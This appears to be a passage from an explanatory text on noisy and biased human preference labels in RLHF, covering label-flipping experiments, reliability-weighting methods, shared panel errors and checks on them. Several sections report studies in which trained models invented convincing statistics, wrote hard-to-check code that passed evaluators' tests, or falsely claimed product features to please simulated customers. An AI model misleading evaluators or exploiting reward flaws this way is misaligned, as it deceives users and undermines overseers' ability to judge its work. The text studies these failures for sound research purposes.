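Wu, whose earlier experiment showed that people seldom object to swapped answers, also tested how wrong labels affect language reward models. He trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. He then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

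The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Accuracy fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving at 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The formula for random errors explains most of this pattern. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same until the error rate e reaches one half, while the gap between the scores shrinks from the start. The formula predicts that the gap halves at an error rate of 25% for close pairs and at a lower rate for clear ones. It does not explain why the larger model was less affected by errors than predicted.

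Errors in the test labels change a reward model's measured accuracy. If the model is right on a share a of the test pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e) × a. For example, a model that is right on 80% of the pairs has a measured accuracy of 74% when 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors come from a habit the labellers share, measured accuracy can instead be too high, because a reward model that has learned the habit will match their wrong answers.

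Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Reversing all of the closest pairs is harsher than ordinary confusion, because a labeller who cannot tell two replies apart will guess and be right about half the time. It is closer to an error that labellers share.

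To see the effect on a model's answers, he generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to choose the best reply from samples of up to 64. He then scored the chosen replies with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. When that same model chose the replies, the average score rose by 0.335. Replies chosen by a reward model trained with half the labels reversed scored no better than replies picked at random, yet that model's own scores for them kept rising as the samples grew.

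With 50% of labels reversed, the model could not have learned to select good replies, because such labels contain no information about which reply is better. Its scores still rose because the highest of several random numbers tends to be larger when there are more of them. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 will on average lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer therefore cannot take rising scores as evidence that the replies are improving.

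The scores of the model trained on random labels had a rank correlation of 0.39 with reply length. When labels carry little information, a reward model may rely on a superficial feature of the text, such as length, which labellers already tend to favour.

The experiment has two main limits. The judge was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so it shares their errors, and Wu puts the noise in those labels at 10–15%. He also chose among 64 replies instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, which might exploit a faulty reward model more thoroughly.

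### Finding and discounting unreliable labels

One way to limit the damage is to look for individual labels that seem wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction reasonably well, discards those that fit badly and reverses those that fit worst. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks with randomly reversed labels. But if most labellers make the same error, the model could learn that error as a general pattern, and the method could then discard or reverse the few correct labels.

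Another approach is to estimate how reliable each person is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this for datasets in which several people judge each pair. Their method assumes that every pair has a hidden true answer: A, B or a tie. It works as follows:

1. For each labeller, set up a table of the chance of giving each answer when the true answer is A, B or a tie. Someone who avoids taking sides, for example, will have a high chance of answering "tie" whatever the truth.
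2. For each pair, calculate the probability of each true answer from the recorded labels and the current tables.
3. Update each labeller's table to fit those probabilities, along with the overall frequency of each true answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle. A labeller's reliability is then the average chance of giving the right answer across the three cases.
5. Label each pair with its most probable answer, and drop the probable ties.
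6. Give each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far the reliable labellers agreed, and multiply its training loss by that weight.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. Leaving ties aside, suppose that two labellers who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and a third who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25,

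which means a 20% chance that A is better. The single reliable labeller outvotes the other two.

For step 6, let H be the entropy of the A and B votes after weighting each by the labeller's reliability. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the weighted votes split evenly. With the default setting, the pair's weight is

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1).

This formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair a weight of 0.50, so an evenly split pair has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

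Huang and colleagues added their method to three ways of training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They tested it with two language models and two datasets, MultiPref, which had 227 labellers, and HelpSteer2. AI judges compared the resulting models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. The method improved 32 of 36 win rates, 15 of them statistically significantly.

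The gains were usually modest. In one typical case, which used direct preference optimisation for training, the new method raised the win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the labels that people had marked as low-confidence instead raised it to 45.2%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had damaged the model. One model's win rate fell from 31.6% to 12.3% after ordinary training on HelpSteer2, and the new method brought it back only to 25.6%.

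Most of the benefit seems to come from relabelling pairs and dropping ties. Without the weights, the method still reached 45.4% in the typical case. With the weights but without the reliability estimates, it reached 42.5%, which is lower than with ordinary training. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every labeller counted equally, so it trained on about 19% fewer pairs. Training took about 19% less time, which the researchers attribute to cleaner data, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain it.

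The HelpSteer2 results are weaker evidence for the theory behind the method because that dataset does not record who gave each label. The researchers treated everyone listed first as one labeller, everyone listed second as another, and so on, so the reliability scores do not describe actual people. Even in MultiPref, many of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

The method's main weakness is that it learns who is reliable only from how people agree. It can therefore penalise a minority taste, as in the earlier example of hidden test questions, where equally careful labellers scored 90% if they shared the trusted group's taste and 58% if they did not. Suppose that three people on a panel of five prefer detailed replies and two prefer short ones. If the method takes the majority's taste as the truth, it will give them about those same ratings on a similar mix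 of pairs. When the panel then splits three to two over a detailed reply, the odds that the detailed one is truly better come out as

(0.9 / 0.1)³ × (0.42 / 0.58)² ≈ 380.

A 60% majority has become a near certainty. The weight in step 6 reduces the pair's influence but does not change which reply it favours, so the policy learns to give everyone detailed replies.

Huang and colleagues describe the hidden answer as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but the calculation still counts any departure from it as a labeller's error. The same problem arises when the minority is right. If four of five panel members choose well-formatted answers without checking the facts, the one who does check them will look the least reliable.

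The safeguards suggested for hidden test questions also apply here. A developer can limit reliability estimates to pairs with a verifiable answer, and use repeated pairs to check consistency on matters of taste. If a labeller often disagrees with the panel but answers repeated pairs consistently, giving that person's labels less weight is a decision about whose preferences count.

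## Using the same people for training and evaluation

A developer may train a policy on a panel's comparisons and then ask the same people whether it beats the old one. If the panel has a bias, such as trusting long answers, the policy learns to exploit it, and the panel then prefers the resulting answers. The win rate alone therefore cannot show how much the policy has really improved.

### How a shared error passes the test

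A labeller's impression of an output has three parts:

impression = q + b + noise.

Here q is the output's true quality, b is the error that the whole panel shares, and the noise varies between people and from one occasion to the next. A reward model trained on enough labels averages out the noise and learns q + b. If Δq and Δb are the changes in quality and shared error from the old policy to the new one, the Bradley-Terry model gives

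panel's win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δq + Δb))).

A judge with the same noise but no shared error would prefer the new policy at a rate of 1 / (1 + exp(−Δq)).

| Change in quality (Δq) | Change in shared error (Δb) | Win rate from the panel | Win rate from an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 38% |

The panel likes all three policies equally, although the second is no better than the old policy and the third is worse. More comparisons from the same people would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

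How much of the gain is real depends on how the original model's outputs vary. The ideal policy described earlier multiplies each output's probability by exp((q + b) / β). Suppose that quality and shared error vary independently across the original outputs, following normal distributions with variances Vq and Vb. Training then raises average quality by Vq / β and average shared error by Vb / β, so the real share of the gain is

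Vq / (Vq + Vb).

With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for shared error, 80% of the gain is real. If the standard deviation for quality is only 0.2, the real share falls to 14%. Shared error is therefore a bigger problem when a model's answers are similar in quality, whether they are all good or all bad because the task is too hard for it. The answers can still differ in length, tone and confidence, so training acts mostly on those differences.

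### Summaries that pleased the panel by copying

In an early example from 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the same contractor and instructions for both the training and final evaluation of a summarisation model. Labellers strongly preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones, although the model mostly copied whole sentences.

Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler form of copying, a rule that takes the first three sentences of the text and needs no training. They chose the model trained on 60,000 human labels over this rule for only 45% of Reddit posts and 40% of news articles.

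But copying had a real benefit. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset for statements that the source did not support:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
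| Trained on labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that did more paraphrasing often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly, so labellers who preferred the copying model were often choosing the more accurate summary.

Labellers also preferred copied text to human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy explained this, so they suspected that labellers were quickly checking for copying. But the paper's accuracy check did not include the human summaries. These can contain details missing from the source, which the instructions told labellers to penalise, so accuracy may explain part of this preference too.

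The researchers also measured how often people picked the same output out of four, both for summaries and for a task that asked for cheerful continuations of a story:

| Who agreed with whom | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

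These figures can be used to test whether the two groups had the same standard. Suppose that they did, that they found the same examples hard, and that they differed only in how much noise they added. Chance-corrected agreement between the groups would then be the geometric mean of the agreement within each:

κ(between) = √(κ(labellers) × κ(researchers)).

For the cheerful continuations, this predicts that a researcher and a labeller will agree 47% of the time, close to the observed 44%. For the summaries, it predicts about 52%, but they agreed only 38%. This gap is nearly three times the published margin of error, which suggests that labellers judged summaries by a different standard from the researchers.

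An inconsistency in the paper weakens this evidence. The main text gives agreement between researchers and labellers as 38% for the continuations and 46% for the summaries. These match the table's figures for agreement between two labellers, so they probably come from the wrong row. If the main text is correct, the gap for summaries shrinks to about 6 points and could be due to chance.

### Learning the task or learning the people

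A model can also pick up the habits of particular people in its training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines this in three datasets of language questions written by crowd workers. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the model's accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The model could also often identify the most prolific writers from their text alone.

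The researchers then tested models on examples written by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of examples. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On two of the three datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points after the researchers moved some of a new writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy had therefore been lower because the model had not seen that writer's style, not because the questions were too hard.

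There was little such effect on the largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples written by 380 people. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test data. But their numbers do not apply directly to preference labelling, because their annotators wrote the text. A labeller who only chooses between two outputs leaves much less personal style for a model to learn.

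While developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI tested whether its models had learned individual labellers' preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They also hired held-out labellers, who supplied no training data and came from the same vendors but did not take the test.

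The held-out labellers ranked the models much as the training labellers did, strongly preferring InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. Labellers who took the same shortcut would also agree more often, so the higher figure does not show that the held-out labellers were more accurate.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by the groups they were trained on. The 2.8-point gap suggests that the models learned mostly what the groups had in common and only a little about particular people.

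The five groups could share an error. If all five preferred confident answers, true or false, a reward model trained on any four would predict the fifth group's choices very well. The experiment is good evidence that InstructGPT did not just learn the tastes of a few contractors, but it cannot show that the contractors' common standard was right.

Another result from the same project shows that preference and truthfulness can diverge. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers. The larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 on this test.

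### Why new labellers may repeat the old errors

New labellers bring different personal tastes, but many errors come from how the work is set up. If the instructions don't cover copying, a new group has no more reason to penalise it than the old one did. A screening test that favours people who share the organiser's tastes will do so again. If checking a claim takes ten minutes, nobody with a two-minute limit will check it. Some habits, such as trusting a fluent answer, are also common among people in general.

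Suppose that a new panel shares a fraction c of the old panel's error. Its win rate for the new policy is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(Δq + c × Δb))).

The policy that gained 1 point in shared error and nothing in quality has a win rate of 73% with the original panel and 69% with a new panel with c = 0.8. A policy that gained 0.8 points in quality and 0.2 in shared error would have the same two win rates if the new panel had none of the old panel's error. Because c is unknown, a developer cannot distinguish these cases from the win rates alone, and could easily read the new panel's result as confirmation that quality improved.

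Working conditions may also cause labellers to share errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labellers under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Labellers who work on similar material for the same vendor could shift in the same direction.

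In one illustration, 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply. This raises the overall preference for that reply from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 to the fitted score gap. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the supportive reply would more than triple.

Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift. It would not reduce the random error by much either, if people who work together give correlated answers. For groups of n labellers with a correlation of r within each group, the effective number of labellers is

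N / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where N is the total number. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labellers are worth about 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training would miss this problem if the same strained workers supplied them.

They propose an audit of the trained model's replies instead. The auditor gives the model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each. The auditor measures features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validation to practical suggestions. The hypothesis predicts strong validation on the distressing prompts and little change on the neutral ones.

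This is a proposal, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured the effect. The percentages and correlations above are illustrative. A company could also produce a similar pattern by deliberately training its model to be warm to distressed users. To link the pattern to stress, researchers would need records of what each labeller had read before each choice, or an experiment that varied the working conditions.

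### Separate evaluators who missed the errors

Tasks with known answers let researchers measure how often evaluators are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks to compare models before and after training.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was typically nearly 4,000 words and would take about a quarter of an hour to read. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

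Two of the three experiments used reward models trained on human judgements. One learned to imitate earlier evaluators, who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the policy earned a reward if its program passed two simple automated tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study showed that their evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. This experiment therefore comes closest to using the same people's habits for both training and evaluation.

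Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task | Source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | People judging arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
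| Questions about a passage | Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple automated tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems the model could solve.

Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had tried less hard with the trained model. On the passages, evaluators used the full three minutes with both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

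The evaluators' written reasons help explain what went wrong. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, evaluators accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but spotted the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.3%.

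As a control, the researchers trained models directly on the correct answers. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators were misled much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward signal, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### Doubts about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that much of the effect could come from faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. Their main objection was to the training code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens (pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. They used an AI model to check the shortened passages and found that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model was not given the passage at all.

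In that situation the policy had little opportunity to become more accurate, and the reward model could not detect whether it had. Nearly all the variation that training could exploit was in how persuasive the answer sounded. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer to about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages cannot fully explain the original result.

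Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the version trained on people's judgements of arguments. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue persuasively for its wrong answers, so we do not know whether the repaired model would mislead people less often.

The programming result is better supported. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues write in a forum version of the critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

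In a reply published with the forum version, Wen's team defended both choices. They noted that popular training software often shortens inputs, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Some labellers do work under those conditions, but a developer would normally give the policy the text it has to answer questions about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models.

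It is better evidence about the evaluators. Whatever made the models persuasive, evaluators who were recruited separately and paid extra for correct judgements still approved more wrong answers than before. A developer who relied on their approval would have concluded that the models had improved.

### Four ways to check a panel's verdict

A developer who suspects a shared error can bring in new labellers, the researchers, experts with more time, or questions with known answers:

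| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New labellers | Tastes specific to the people who supplied the training labels | Errors caused by the instructions, the time limit or common human habits |
| Researchers | Labellers misunderstanding the task or using a different standard | Errors the researchers make too, and bias towards their own model |
| Experts with more time | Mistakes that take knowledge or careful checking to find | Errors outside their speciality, and disputes over what counts as good |
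| Known answers | Errors that everyone makes, including experts | Qualities with no correct answer, such as tone |

Using new labellers is the easiest check to arrange, and it is more informative if they also work under different conditions. For example, a developer could have them all judge the same pairs, giving half of them the original time limit and the other half as long as they want. If the policy's win rate falls only in the second group, the original panel probably had too little time.

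Researchers know what they meant by the instructions, so they can notice when labellers have learned something else. Ziegler and colleagues routinely checked their models by judging outputs themselves, because they knew they would try to do the task honestly. They felt uneasy about publishing the results and reported only the accuracy counts above. Researchers who judge outputs should at least not know which model produced each one. Even then, high agreement between researchers and labellers, such as the 77% in the 2020 summarisation project, shows only that they have similar standards. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs can be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

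Experts can notice things that other labellers miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts and crowd workers who judged replies to people with personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Group size may partly explain this difference, since a larger group is more likely to include one dissenter.

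Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not be enough. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an AI model's judgement of an answer. They switched to the model's view more often when the question was further from their speciality. The model's explanations may have corrected real mistakes, but experts would also be less able to spot a persuasive but false explanation on those questions. Even qualified people can apply very different standards, as the three psychiatrists described earlier did.

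Known answers are the only one of the four that does not depend on the evaluators' judgement at the time, although someone has to establish the answers first. When no answer exists in advance, a developer can sometimes wait to see what happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers who asked a chatbot which product to buy. When an AI judge rated the advice immediately, training made the simulated customers more satisfied but led them to worse purchases. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had a feature the customer needed, though neither did. When the judge saw the purchase's outcome before giving feedback, both satisfaction and the quality of the purchases rose. Because the training feedback came from an AI model, the experiment shows how the problem can arise but not how often people would be fooled.

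A test with known answers also has to measure the same ability as the comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. An AI judge, not human voters, decided the win rates. The lower knowledge score does not rule out a real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask, because chat examples would not be expected to teach a model many new facts. A fairer check would use Arena-style questions with verifiable answers.

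The checks also differ in how much labelling they need. In the example where the policy gained only in shared error, it won 73% of the panel's comparisons and 50% of an unbiased judge's. Detecting that difference 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 90 independent comparisons from each. If the developer instead uses new labellers who share 80% of the error, the policy wins 69% of their comparisons, and detecting the difference takes more than 2,500 comparisons from each panel. A test with a few hundred comparisons would probably find no significant difference, which could lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the original panel was unbiased.
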